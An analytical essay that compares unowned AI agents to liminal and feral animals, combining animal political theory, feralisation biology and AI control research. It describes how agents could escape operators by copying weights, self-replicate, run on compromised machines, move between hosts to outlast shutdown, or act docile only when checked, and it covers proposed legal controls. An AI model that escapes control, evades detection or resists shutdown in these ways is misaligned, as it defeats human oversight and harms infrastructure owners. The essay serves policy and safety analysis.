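# Liminal Animals as a Model for Unowned AI Agents

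## Liminal animals and unowned AI agents: what the terms mean

Liminal animals are unowned animals that live among people, in places people have built and often on food people throw away. Rats, urban foxes and city pigeons are the usual examples. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps. An unowned agent keeps doing this although no identifiable person or organisation owns or directs it, which puts it in a position that looks similar to that of liminal animals. The existing word for things that escape human control and carry on is "feral", which describes where they came from. "Liminal" is a rival description based on how they live now.

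A rat lives in the wall of a restaurant, though nobody put it there. It eats scraps from the kitchen floor at night, keeps warm behind the ovens and avoids the staff. The restaurant's owner owns the wall but not the rat. She can block the hole or set a trap, but she can't assign the rat tasks. If she sells the restaurant, little changes for the rat as long as the next occupant also cooks there.

Suppose a programmer rents a server, puts money into an account and starts an agent that buys and resells internet domain names. Then the programmer disappears. The agent doesn't need anyone to watch it, so it goes on buying and selling. The profits cover the rent, and the hosting company sees a customer who pays on time.

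No published work appears to apply the category of liminal animal to unowned AI agents. The comparison must draw on literatures that developed separately, mainly the political theory of animals and research on AI control, and applying ideas about animals to software requires inference at each step.

### Two questions, three groups

"Liminal" comes from the Latin *limen*, a threshold. Anthropologists used the word before it was applied to animals, as *Animal History in the Modern City* (Wischermann, Steinbrecher and Howell, 2019) recounts. In 1909, Arnold van Gennep used it for the middle phase of a rite of passage, when a person has left one status and has not yet entered the next. In the political theory of animals, the word no longer implies a passage. A rat living in a wall is liminal, for example, but is not moving toward another status. Wischermann and colleagues regret this change and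 find the political version "curiously static", but a static sense suits the question about agents, which is what status they have for as long as they run.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, of Queen's University in Canada, gave the word "liminal" its political use in their book *Zoopolis* (2011). Animal rights theorists had long focused mainly on whether animals have the kind of moral standing that gives them rights. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that they do, because animals are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad. They then ask what follows from the different relations people have with different animals. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) give the example of wolves and dogs. A dog is a domesticated wolf, so the two have the same intrinsic moral status. But people brought dogs into their society and bred them to depend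 on human care, so they owe dogs things they do not owe wolves.

In *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka sort these relations by whether the animals share a place with humans and whether they share a society with them. Animals share a place with humans if they live on the same ground, and a society if they belong to a common scheme of cooperation whose members learn its norms and divide its benefits and burdens.

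| | Shares a society with humans | Does not share a society with humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shares a place with humans** | Domesticated animals | Liminal animals |
| **Does not share a place with humans** | No group | Wild animals |

For domesticated animals, the answer to both questions is yes. People confined them and bred them over generations to live and work closely with humans, which strengthened the capacities for trust and communication that cooperation needs. Wild animals, on this scheme, live far from people in both senses, for example in the ocean or the boreal forest. Liminal animals are in between, because they live in the city but take no part in its society. Many actively avoid people, and Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that a good number have become nocturnal in cities, although their wild relatives are active by day. Nobody has a duty to help raise young coyotes,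 and coyotes do not look to people for company or protection.

Each group would have a different political status: domesticated animals would be citizens, wild animals would govern themselves on their own territory, and liminal animals would have denizenship, the right to live in a place without being members of its society.

The empty cell in the table is for groups that share a society with people but not a place. Animals can hardly cooperate with people they never meet, so none fit there. But a software agent that answers a shop's customers may run in a data centre on another continent and still take part in the shop's work. If the scheme is to apply to agents at all, "place" has to mean something like the machines, accounts and networks that people use, regardless of physical distance. This stretches the original idea, though perhaps tolerably, since a server is at least literally a human-built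 environment.

Liminal animals are not self-sufficient. In *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, the legal philosopher Edmundson points out that they do not normally depend on particular humans, but do depend on the food waste and small habitats that human settlements provide. A rat that eats restaurant scraps, for example, can manage without any particular restaurant owner but would have more trouble if all the restaurants closed.

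### Individuals, and the trouble with the definition

The scheme classifies individual animals, not species. *Liminal Animals*, a doctoral thesis by Expósito Teixeira (2025), illustrates this with pigeons of the same species. A pigeon that lives freely in a city is liminal, a racing pigeon kept in a loft is domestic, and a pigeon that nests on a sea cliff is wild but not liminal. *From Conflict to Coexistence* (Brouwer, 2023) makes the same point about cats and adds that a cat can change category during its life.

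Brouwer also describes a borderline case from her own family. For five or six years, her grandfather put out cheese rind for the mice around his greenhouse, and eventually he hid pieces in the kitchen for the mice that lived in the walls and cupboards. Although he fed the mice, they had no owner, and he did not decide what they did. Help from a known person therefore does not by itself take an animal out of the liminal group, and it would be odd to stop counting an agent as unowned merely because somebody knowingly lets it use a spare computer.

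Expósito Teixeira makes a more serious complaint, that Donaldson and Kymlicka never settle which features an animal must have to be liminal. In *Zoopolis*, they describe liminal animals as having adapted to human settlement, as exploiting its opportunities, as drawn to it, and as dependent and vulnerable in particular ways. The complaint is fair, and it matters more for software, because a loose description that everyone can apply to a squirrel gives little guidance about a program. His replacement uses two tests. An animal is wild if humans control its life little or not at all, and a wild animal is liminal if it lives where there is significant human presence, which can mean people or just their roads and buildings. These tests give some surprising results, since a tiger in a zoo counts as domestic and a feral dog counts as liminal.

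These tests are easier to apply than the original ones, but they leave out the question about society. Much of Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory depends on that question, since an animal could be free of human control and still be a cooperating member of a household or a farm. Both versions give the same result for the rat, but they could give different results for an agent that nobody controls and that trades with people all day.

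### The kinds of liminal animal, and what the later book changes

Chapter 7 of *Zoopolis* distinguishes four kinds of liminal animal:

- Opportunists are adaptable animals that have learned to live well in human settlements, such as raccoons and crows. Others of their species often manage without people.
- Niche specialists are less flexible and rely on some particular thing that people do. The dormouse that lives in farm hedgerows is in trouble if farmers pull the hedges out.
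- Introduced exotics are animals from elsewhere that people brought in and that then escaped, or that someone let go. The parakeets now living in many European cities belong here.
- Feral animals are domesticated animals that have got away from human control, together with their descendants. Street cats are the familiar case.

This list combines two criteria. Opportunists and niche specialists differ in how they survive, while exotics and feral animals differ from the rest in how they arrived. One animal can therefore fit two categories. A street cat, for example, is feral by descent and may also be an opportunist. For unowned agents, it is better to apply each criterion separately.

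In their essay on the later book, *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), Donaldson and Kymlicka group the animals somewhat differently. The first group is synanthropes, species that thrive in human-made surroundings, such as the brown rat and the house mouse, which they say live only where people build. The next groups are opportunists, and seasonal migrants that arrive for the resources or because their own habitat is disappearing. A note adds animals stranded in pockets of habitat surrounded by development, and formerly domesticated species that have in effect gone wild again, including pigeons and some populations of pigs, camels and horses. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore still count animals of feral descent as liminal. The project description in Northeastern University's *Liminal Animals* appears to exclude formerly domesticated animals but lists pigeons as an example, which seems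 inconsistent because pigeons were once domesticated.

The 2025 book keeps the three main groups and the idea of bounded membership, the view that a self-governing community needs some way of telling members from outsiders. It no longer uses the word "sovereignty" for the rights of wild animals. Donaldson told Meijer, in *Doing Politics with Animals*, that some readers had taken the word as a defence of the nation-state, when she and Kymlicka had meant collective self-government.

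The larger change, which Kymlicka explained to Hirtenfelder (2026) in the podcast interview *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, concerns liminal animals directly. The new book separates two kinds of political community, one for those who share a society and one for those who only share a place, and puts humans, domesticated animals and liminal animals together in the second. Political theory usually assumes that people who govern themselves together form one society. Donaldson's example in the interview is the high-speed railway that Canada plans between Toronto and Quebec City. The line would serve Canadian society, but it would also cut across a north–south corridor that many kinds of animal travel along. Those animals have a stake in the same land as the passengers, even though they form no society with them or with one another.

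This makes the liminal group easier to describe. In an earlier interview, GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka introduced liminal animals largely by saying that they do not cooperate with people as domesticated animals do and lack the separate territory that wild animals have. In the newer account, they and their human neighbours share a place that somebody has to govern.

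### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent runs as a loop, and if the loop stops, only files are left. A fairly ordinary program, often called the scaffold, sends the AI model a text describing the task and what has happened so far. The model's reply names the next action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the updated text back to the model.

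The loop needs a model. An agent can run its own copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, or it can send each request to a company that runs the model on its own computers. That company is involved in every step and can end the agent by cancelling one account, provided it can tell which account is the agent's. No such company can cut off an agent that runs its own copy, but that agent needs far more hardware. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold that much, so the agent needs at least two such chips or a compressed copy of the model.

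An agent also needs computing power, and even one that borrows its model needs a little to run the scaffold. It needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open its hosting account, email address, payment account and anything else it uses. Most agents also need money to rent machines and pay model fees. When an agent uses machines without permission, someone else pays for the rent and electricity.

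Any of these can fail. A card can expire, a company can retire an old model, and a website can change its login page. An agent that nobody looks after will probably stop, and the domain trader keeps going only because its work happens to earn enough and nothing has broken yet. Unowned agents that last are therefore a selected group, like rats that have survived two winters in the same building.

### Ownership and direction

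Legal ownership of an agent is rarely simple. One company may hold the rights in the model, another may own the server, and the person who wrote the scaffold and opened the accounts may own or license the rest. When people ask who owns an agent, they usually mean that last person, who is entitled to run that combination of parts or shut it down. This usage is adequate, but an agent without such an owner still runs on someone's server, just as a rat with no owner may live in someone's wall.

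Whether anyone directs an agent is a question of fact. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out, and it requires that whoever is in control can keep setting and changing goals. The paper is about whether people can still get what they want from the world, which is a broader question than whether they can steer one machine. Narrowed to a single agent, though, its definition gives a usable test for direction, which is whether anyone can change what the agent is working towards and have the change take effect. The programmer who vanished chose the agent's goal, but nobody can change it now, so nobody directs the agent.

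Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The hosting company can switch off the server but cannot make the agent do anything else, and the restaurateur is in the same position with the rat. So somebody may still be able to stop an agent that nobody directs. Such an agent isn't necessarily directing itself in any interesting sense either, since a program can keep following old instructions without ever setting a goal of its own.

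An agent can have an owner but no director, or a director who does not own it. If the programmer has died, the heirs may well own an agent they have never heard of and that nobody directs. If a thief copies a company's agent and puts it to work, the thief directs it without owning it. Only an agent that has neither an owner nor a director is unowned in the sense meant here, so the thief's agent is not unowned, however well the thief hides. Someone who finds a strange process on a server may have no quick way of telling whether it has no director or one who is hiding.

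### Four ways to end up with neither

An agent could end up without an owner or a director if it is abandoned, escapes, is deliberately released, or is created by another agent and never has either. Some of these routes are more direct than others.

Abandonment is the simplest way for an agent to become unowned. Someone loses interest and throws away the login details, or a firm closes and nobody cancels the server. Nobody directs the agent once the last person who could change its goal can't or no longer cares to. Heirs or creditors may still hold legal title for years. The animal parallel is a cat left behind when the family moves.

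In an escape, the agent copies its weights and scaffold to a machine that its operator does not control, or uses credentials that let it work outside the operator's control. The operator can no longer direct the agent but presumably keeps whatever legal rights it had in the software, much as a burglary does not transfer title. An escaped agent therefore has an owner but no director, and it would become fully unowned only if something else happened, such as the owner giving up its claim. An agent that relies on a company's hosted model cannot escape that company by copying its own scaffold, because the copy still has to send every request to the company.

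An agent with money and credentials can also open a new account and start another agent. If a person owns and directs the first agent, that person has a decent claim to the new one, as a farmer has to a calf. But if the first agent was already unowned, no person ever owned the new agent or chose to start it. This route is closest to that of the rat, whose ancestors also had no owners.

Finally, a builder may deliberately release an agent so that no one directs it. The builder gives the agent the only keys to its money, arranges for it to earn enough to cover its expenses, and keeps no means of changing it. Proponents call this a self-sovereign agent. Whether the builder can also give up ownership just by announcing it depends on the law, not the agent's design.

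### Four features for comparing cases

Four features can help to distinguish one unowned agent from another and to identify the animal each most resembles. Ownership is not one of them, since unowned agents by definition have no owner.

One is the agent's origin, meaning who or what made it, for what purpose, and by which of the four routes it came to be on its own. "Feral" describes origin, because it applies only to animals that were once domesticated or descend from domesticated ones. The brown rat in the restaurant isn't feral, because it doesn't descend from domesticated animals.

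Unowned agents also differ in whether they depend on one supplier or on a kind of supply. An agent tied to a single company's model is like the dormouse, and may stop for good when that company closes an account. An agent that has its own weights and can rent computing from any of a dozen hosts is closer to the rat as Edmundson describes it, which needs the settlement but no particular person in it.

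An "unowned" agent may still be under someone's direction to some degree, and that degree can change over time. A founder may keep one emergency key, or a stranger may discover that the agent obeys instructions sent to a certain address. Expósito Teixeira likewise has to judge, case by case, how much control is left over cats that roam all day and come home to eat.

The last feature is whose machine the agent runs on, and on what terms. Rented infrastructure is computing power that someone pays for and uses with the provider's consent. Compromised infrastructure is machines or accounts used without their owner's permission. Renting has no good counterpart among animals. The rat has never had the restaurant owner's consent, whereas the domain-trading agent has an account in good standing, even if the hosting company believes a person is still behind it.

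## The case that unowned agents are liminal

The case for calling unowned agents liminal is that some of them would depend on people the way liminal animals do. A rat needs a city's waste and warm buildings, but it doesn't need any particular resident. Similarly, some unowned agents would need computers that people build and power, but not any particular person's computer. If so, neither "wild" nor "domesticated" describes these agents well, which leaves "liminal".

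### Needing people in general

Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, propose a test for this kind of dependence. If people's resources disappear, a dependent population should die out or shrink sharply in numbers or range. The dependence must also last over generations. American black bears that scavenge in towns don't meet this standard, because they use human food only when it happens to be there. Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues (2016), in *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, similarly distinguish living in a place from depending on it. Kestrels, for example, roost in buildings but don't need them.

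That test is about people in general. The liminal category also needs a test about particular people, which is whether the animal can carry on if one household or restaurant stops providing for it. A city rat usually can, but a caged hamster cannot.

An agent that runs its own weights depends on people in general, since it stops when the electricity does. It depends on them more strictly than a rat does, because brown rats have lived for generations on remote islands with hardly any people, and software has no comparable place to run. The agent is therefore not "wild" in Donaldson and Kymlicka's sense, which requires a life away from people. It would be wild in Expósito Teixeira's wider sense, which covers any animal that people don't control, but so would every liminal animal.

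It is less obvious whether the agent depends on any particular person. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of these agents copied their weights and scaffold to another machine, and the copies then ran without any outside supplier. The researchers had told the agents to do this and had built easy targets for them, so the result shows only what such agents can do when asked.

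A rat whose restaurant closes can walk next door, but an agent whose server loses power can't do anything. It survives only if it already has a copy elsewhere, or a program elsewhere that will restart it. The survivor is therefore often a line of copies, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats persistence as a property of the lineage. This fits the ecologists' test, which is about populations over generations, better than it fits Expósito Teixeira's categories, which classify individuals.

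Liminal animals support themselves, and a liminal agent would have to do the same by finding its own hosts, money or access. Dependence on human infrastructure isn't enough, because an abandoned website with ten years of prepaid hosting is also dependent on it. Requiring agents to support themselves excludes the website, though perhaps not an abandoned computer worm.

An unowned agent that meets these conditions isn't wild, and it isn't domesticated either, because nobody owns or directs it. If wild, domesticated and liminal are the only options, the agent must be liminal. At this stage, the label only describes how the agent lives and doesn't imply that the agent is sentient.

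### Three animals and three agents

The brown rat shelters in landfills, sewers and abandoned buildings and eats the plentiful food that people throw away. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite figures for New York City of about 2.6 kilograms of food litter dropped in the streets per person each year, and at least 50 kilograms of household food waste, although nobody knows how much of this animals eat. People lose nothing when rats eat this food, since they had already discarded it. But rats also gnaw wiring, spoil stock and spread disease. This damage and the exterminator's bill fall mostly on whoever occupies the building, who often learns about the rat late, from droppings or noises.

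The rat's closest counterpart is an agent that runs on compromised infrastructure and takes its processor time, memory and electricity. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a program and ran it on an isolated test network. It spread between machines and ran an open-weight model on some of those it took over. On a real network, the owners of those machines would have paid for its computing, and no model company could have cut it off. The program was never unowned, because the researchers built it and kept it contained, but it would have got its resources in the same way if they had vanished.

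Spare computing power looks a bit like kitchen scraps, but a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, and the owner can no longer trust the machine or the data on it. The owner probably doesn't know about the agent at first. Air and colleagues list signs such as unusual activity on the graphics chips and very large file transfers, but note that both are routine wherever people work with AI models.

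Rats are also less choosy than agents about where they live. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have graphics chips with enough memory to hold an agent's own weights. An agent also may not be wary of people. Guan and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave their program no means of covering its tracks. Agents that stay out of sight may last longer, so the surviving agents could end up looking wary, but this is a guess.

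City pigeons feed in the open on spilled food and on bread that people knowingly throw to them, while the owners of nearby buildings clean up the droppings. This food supply can fail quickly. When lockdowns in 2020 emptied Singapore's open-air food centres, the number of pigeons there fell by more than half. Fawthrop and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of food, though some of the birds may have gone elsewhere. Expósito Teixeira cites a study of 1994 and 1995 which found that young pigeons in Barcelona often starved.

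An agent in the pigeon's position lives on payments from many customers, or on the free accounts that companies offer to attract users. A customer who buys a useful translation from it loses nothing. The company behind a free account does bear a cost, but it has chosen to bear that cost for anyone who follows its rules. Both know that they are dealing with an account, and both may well assume that there is a person behind it. A man who throws bread to pigeons makes no such mistake, so the comparison is weakest on what the host knows. (Whether paying rent is a way of taking part in society is a separate dispute.)

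Qu and colleagues write the condition for living on payments as $E[R] \geq C$, where $E[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period and $C$ is everything it spends in that period, including model calls, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Air and colleagues put the rent of one data-centre chip, which is enough to run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour. That comes to roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year before any other expense.

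Running out of money is less final for an agent than starvation is for a pigeon. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty, and a payment from anyone can revive it, even decades later. But an agent also needs somewhere to run, which money does not guarantee. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a wallet does not free an agent from human control, because operators can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on. Qu and colleagues describe a stage at which an agent pays its own costs but is tied to one host or account, and closing that account can stop it however much money it has.

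An urban fox may visit many gardens in a night, taking scraps from one, digging up the lawn of another and sleeping under a shed in a third. No household supports it in any important sense. The damage, such as a torn bin bag or a lost hen, is spread over the neighbourhood, and many residents rarely see the fox. Expósito Teixeira deliberately includes foxes that never come to anyone's door, because they still live among people's roads and buildings.

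The matching agent moves between hosts. At the stage that Qu and colleagues call replication-persistent, an agent rents a new server, transfers its keys and memory there, and keeps running, so it doesn't depend on any one host. The lineage lasts as long as new copies start faster than people can shut old ones down. If the agent pays rent, the servers' owners lose little or nothing. If it breaks in, each owner pays for a short stay. An owner might notice the agent on their own server but would not see the other servers it used, so possibly nobody could add up the total cost.

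The fox is the least dependent of the three animals, since foxes also live in woods and farmland. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues place populations, not whole species, on a scale of dependence on people, so a town's foxes may rank as more dependent than foxes in the countryside. Agents have no comparable population that depends less on people. An agent that changes hosts moves like a fox, but it needs people at least as much as a rat does.

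### Somebody owns the building

A householder can trap an unowned mouse without first checking whether it belongs to anyone, because the house is theirs. Likewise, the owner of a compromised computer can delete the agent, change the passwords or shut the machine down, and a hosting company can close an account that breaks its terms. Neither has to settle who owns the agent, or whether anyone does. But they can act only on their own systems, so they can't remove a copy on someone else's server, just as a householder can't trap the mice next door.

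Blockchains are the hardest case for this argument. Hu and Fangting describe infrastructure in which thousands of independent computers hold the same record, so the record survives if one owner switches off a computer. The infrastructure can also include sealed hardware that keeps an agent's keys secret, even from whoever deployed it. But a large AI model still has to run on somebody's chips, and presumably that person can turn them off. The infrastructure still has owners, although there are many of them and no single owner can remove an agent from all of it.

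This is also the main reason to give dependence more weight than ancestry in daily decisions. Suppose a street cat and a raccoon raid the same bin. The cat is feral and the raccoon isn't, but a tighter lid stops both. Or suppose an administrator finds two strange agents on her server, one that escaped from a laboratory and one that a former employee left running. For both, she needs to know what the agent is using, how it got access and whether it will start again somewhere else. Ancestry helps with other questions, such as who should pay for the damage and which old instructions the agent might still obey. Hu and Fangting prefer the word "feral" partly because these agents once had a person who answered for them and now have none. But the administrator can lock both agents out before anyone traces where they came from.

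### An agent that one company feeds

The argument is much weaker for an agent that calls one company's hosted model. Such an agent can move more easily than one with its own weights, because it only has to take its scaffold, memory and keys, whereas the largest model that Air and colleagues' agents copied takes up about 119 gigabytes. But it still depends on the model company wherever it runs, and if its account closes, every copy that shares the account stops.

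An agent that relies on one model company most resembles an animal that gets all its food from a single household. Expósito Teixeira reports the philosopher Josh Milburn's view that someone who is responsible for becoming an animal's only source of food has made it something like a family member and must go on feeding it. A model company hardly takes on such a duty by accepting a card payment. Still, an animal that relies on one household has a different relation to people from one that lives off the whole street, and the same seems true of an agent that relies on one company, so "liminal" fits that agent poorly.

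An animal can depend on people for one resource and not for another. Barn swallows nest on buildings but, as Fawthrop and colleagues note, probably don't eat human food directly. An agent could likewise have many hosts to choose from but only one source for its model, in which case the model company's decision would matter more than any host's.

Some hosted agents are less dependent on a single supplier. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, a service that sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account. Because the weights are public, several companies can offer the same model, and an agent that can switch between them resembles a cat that eats at several back doors. But an agent that has its own weights and can find only one machine large enough to run them is as dependent as a pet. An agent's independence rests on whether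 it can replace a supplier it loses, which having its own weights usually makes easier but doesn't guarantee.

An agent might also replace a closed model with an open one. Air and colleagues tested agents that ran on Claude and GPT models. The agents could not copy those models' weights, so they copied Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The new installation could follow the same instructions, but it would run on a different model. It is unclear whether the old agent has survived or a new one has taken its place, as when another fox moves into an empty den.

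The domain trader whose programmer disappeared could therefore belong on either side. If it uses a closed model that only one company offers, it is like an animal that one household feeds. If it can buy the same open model from five sellers and rent a server from any of a dozen hosts, it is much like a city pigeon.

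## The case that unowned agents are feral

People make every AI agent. A company trains the model and rewards the kinds of answer it wants, and somebody writes the scaffold and the first instructions. When the domain trader's programmer disappears, the agent keeps the same weights and instructions, so what it does still comes largely from what people put into it. On this view, an unowned agent is more like a street cat, whose ancestors people kept for thousands of years, than like a rat. Knowing what people made the agent for should therefore help predict what it will do.

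A premise of the argument is that an agent's history still shapes it after control ends. Animals provide some evidence on this, because people have lost pets and livestock for as long as they have kept them.

### What stays and what fades in feral animals

Feralisation is the process by which domesticated animals or plants come to live and breed without people's help. Feral animals may live in a city, and people may feed them, but nobody deliberately helps them breed any more. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) review the evidence in *Getting Back to Nature* and conclude that feralisation is not domestication in reverse, because some domestic traits disappear, others remain, and some populations turn into something new.

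Feral animals tend to become wary again. Feral roosters are more aggressive towards other birds, more alert to predators and more afraid of unfamiliar things than domestic roosters are. Some of this may be learned, and Gering and colleagues note that nobody has systematically separated what feral animals learn from what they inherit.

Rabbits provide the genetic evidence. Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations*, sequenced the genomes of 297 rabbits from three continents. Natural selection had tended to remove the gene variants that domestication had made more common. Andrade's explanation, in Uppsala University's *From pets to pests* (2024), is that tameness helps a rabbit live close to people but does not help it survive in the wild. Variants with milder effects, such as a paler coat, sometimes persisted. However, the introduced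 rabbits had both wild and domestic ancestors, so some wild variants were there from the start, which probably made the change easier.

Brain size reverts less readily. Domestic animals usually have smaller brains for their bodies than their wild relatives, and feral populations mostly keep the smaller brain. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured the skulls of feral pigs in Australia, where pigs have lived wild for up to about 200 years. The feral pigs' brains were 14% smaller than those of wild boar and did not differ significantly from those of domestic pigs. But the domestic pigs in the comparison were European breeds, and the feral ones probably have Asian ancestors too. Gering and colleagues warn that such mismatches are a common weakness in this research.

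Mink are an exception. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) compared wild American mink with mink from Polish fur farms and with feral mink in Poland, which had bred in the wild for more than 40 generations. Relative to skull length, the farmed minks' braincases were 23% to 29% smaller than those of wild mink, while the feral minks' were only 7% to 8% smaller. The gap narrowed mainly because the feral mink had become smaller while their braincases stayed about the same size.

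Other feral animals end up somewhere between wild and domestic. In *From wild to domestic and in between*, Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues (2025) examined 912 rabbit skulls and found that feral rabbits have face and braincase proportions between those of wild and domestic rabbits. Their skull shape also changes with size in a way that matches neither group.

A trait that seems to have returned to its wild form can still have a domestic history. Farmers selected rice that holds its seeds until harvest, but weedy rice, which descends from the crop, drops them again. Gering and colleagues report that weedy rice in the United States still carries the crop's version of a key gene for holding seeds. It regained the ability to drop them through changes elsewhere in its genome.

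Feral animals do not lose the effects of domestication after any standard number of generations. The pigs and the mink show that the timing depends heavily on the species and the trait. Tameness is among the traits that fade, which is worrying for agents because it is the trait people would most like an unowned agent to keep.

### AI development as domestication

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, applies the idea of domestication to AI. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition will produce selfish AIs. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. He argues that AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, companies copy some and drop others,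 and later systems resemble the ones they came from. Since natural selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves, he expects it to favour AIs that do the same.

Boudry and Friederich reply that domestication also meets Lewontin's conditions. Evolution that meets this minimum can still be more or less Darwinian, depending on, among other things, how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how much intelligent beings steer the process. On a farm, the "fittest" animal is the one the farmer wants to breed from. If the farmer wants docile animals, even intense competition for a place in the herd will produce them.

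They think a market can work in the same way. A company that sells AI has to please its customers and satisfy regulators, and neither wants a system that disobeys. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry describes the resulting systems as obedient and helpful, to the point of being annoyingly cautious and flattering. He argues that deception is a disadvantage in this market because a laboratory that notices it will train the next version to stop.

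This reassurance depends on people remaining in charge of which AIs get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Such AIs would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, through an accident or because someone malicious releases them. He expects a long struggle that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

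"Feral" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, because it covers only agents that are subject to natural selection. The domain trader has no supervisor, but if it never copies itself, there is no population for selection to act on. It would then be feral only in the ordinary sense, and Boudry and Friederich's warning wouldn't apply to it.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose paper Boudry quotes at length, find the comparison with livestock too comforting. Breeders select cattle for traits such as milk yield, which have little to do with whether people can control a cow. AI companies select for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let people control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. But that example offers little reassurance, because a chess program can only move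 pieces on a board, whereas an agent has credentials and can rent servers.

They also object that deception and hidden triggers make it hard for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks it is too early to call what language models do deception, and he uses his point about retraining to answer the rest of the objection. But a laboratory can only retrain a model to remove deception that it catches. If training rewards a model for seeming docile to its testers, the model may be docile mainly when someone is checking. This is a serious problem for the argument from origin, because nobody is checking an unowned agent.

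Not everyone who breeds AIs wants them docile. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that attackers can take a model that a company made docile and select it for offensive skill. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only by people with bad intentions. He seems right, but then a domesticated AI need not be gentle. Gering and colleagues note that people have likewise bred fighting bulls and cockerels to be more aggressive.

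A commenter on Boudry's essay applies the idea of descent more strictly, arguing that wolves are wild because people never controlled their evolution, while feral dogs descend from animals that people shaped. By the same reasoning, "there is no such thing as 'wild' AI", and an AI that has escaped human control can only be feral. The commenter adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, and expects an AI that people selected for docility to stay fairly docile too.

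The point about descent seems correct, even for an agent created by another unowned agent, since the new agent still runs on a model that people trained. The prediction about docility has much less support, because the comment's only evidence for it is the dogs, and the rabbits are evidence against it.

Biologists disagree about whether a feral line can become wild again. Japanese quail have lived free in Hawaii for many generations, and one view is that they have lost their domesticity and can now count as wild. *Going Wild in the City*, a 2023 review of feral animals in urban areas, rejects this view, partly because the birds probably lost genetic diversity during domestication.

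### Pythons in the Everglades

*Python Hunting* (2025), by the lawyers Kerri Lynn Stone and Joshua Stone, compares abandoned machines to the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, perhaps thinking that a single python would soon die or never find a mate. The snakes bred, and the region's raccoons, opossums and rabbits have largely disappeared.

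Stone and Stone focus on AI-controlled physical objects, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots and drones. They imagine a taxi that keeps carrying passengers after its owner has gone and pays for its power out of the fares. This taxi is similar to the domain trader, but it can also physically injure people. An automatic lawnmower might also keep mowing after the household has moved away.

When such a machine does harm, Stone and Stone expect that there may be "nobody to sue". A lawsuit can help if the victim can trace an owner who can afford to pay, or can claim against an insurance policy or valuable hardware. But owners die, move away or go out of business, and the people who released the pythons were unidentified hobbyists and breeders. Even if Florida could identify one of them, that person could hardly pay to restore the Everglades. With AI, it may also not yet be settled in law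 who the wrongdoer is when a machine acts on its own.

They therefore want most of the rules to apply before anyone loses control of a machine, and they borrow many of them from the law on exotic animals:

- Inventors and manufacturers of risky machines would need licences, as would importers and owners. Each type of machine would also have to pass tests before anyone could sell it.
- Each individual machine would carry a tag that identifies its registered owner, much like a car's number plate, and might need regular inspection.
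- Releasing a risky machine without control over it could be a crime.
- Some machines would need a kill switch, or a feature that stops them from replicating once their owners have abandoned them. Others might have to contain parts that wear out.

A bond or insurance policy would cover damage, and licence fees could fund a bounty for capturing abandoned machines, an idea they take from Florida's "somewhat effective" python bounties. To test for abandonment, they suggest that a regulator could ask the registered owner to give the machine an instruction. If the machine didn't carry it out in time, the owner would have failed to show control. This is close to asking whether anyone directs an agent, and it would work for software as well as for a taxi.

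Some of the other rules would be harder to apply to agents. A taxi's number plate stays on unless someone unscrews it, but an agent that can edit its own files might delete its tag or kill switch, and so might anyone who copies the agent.

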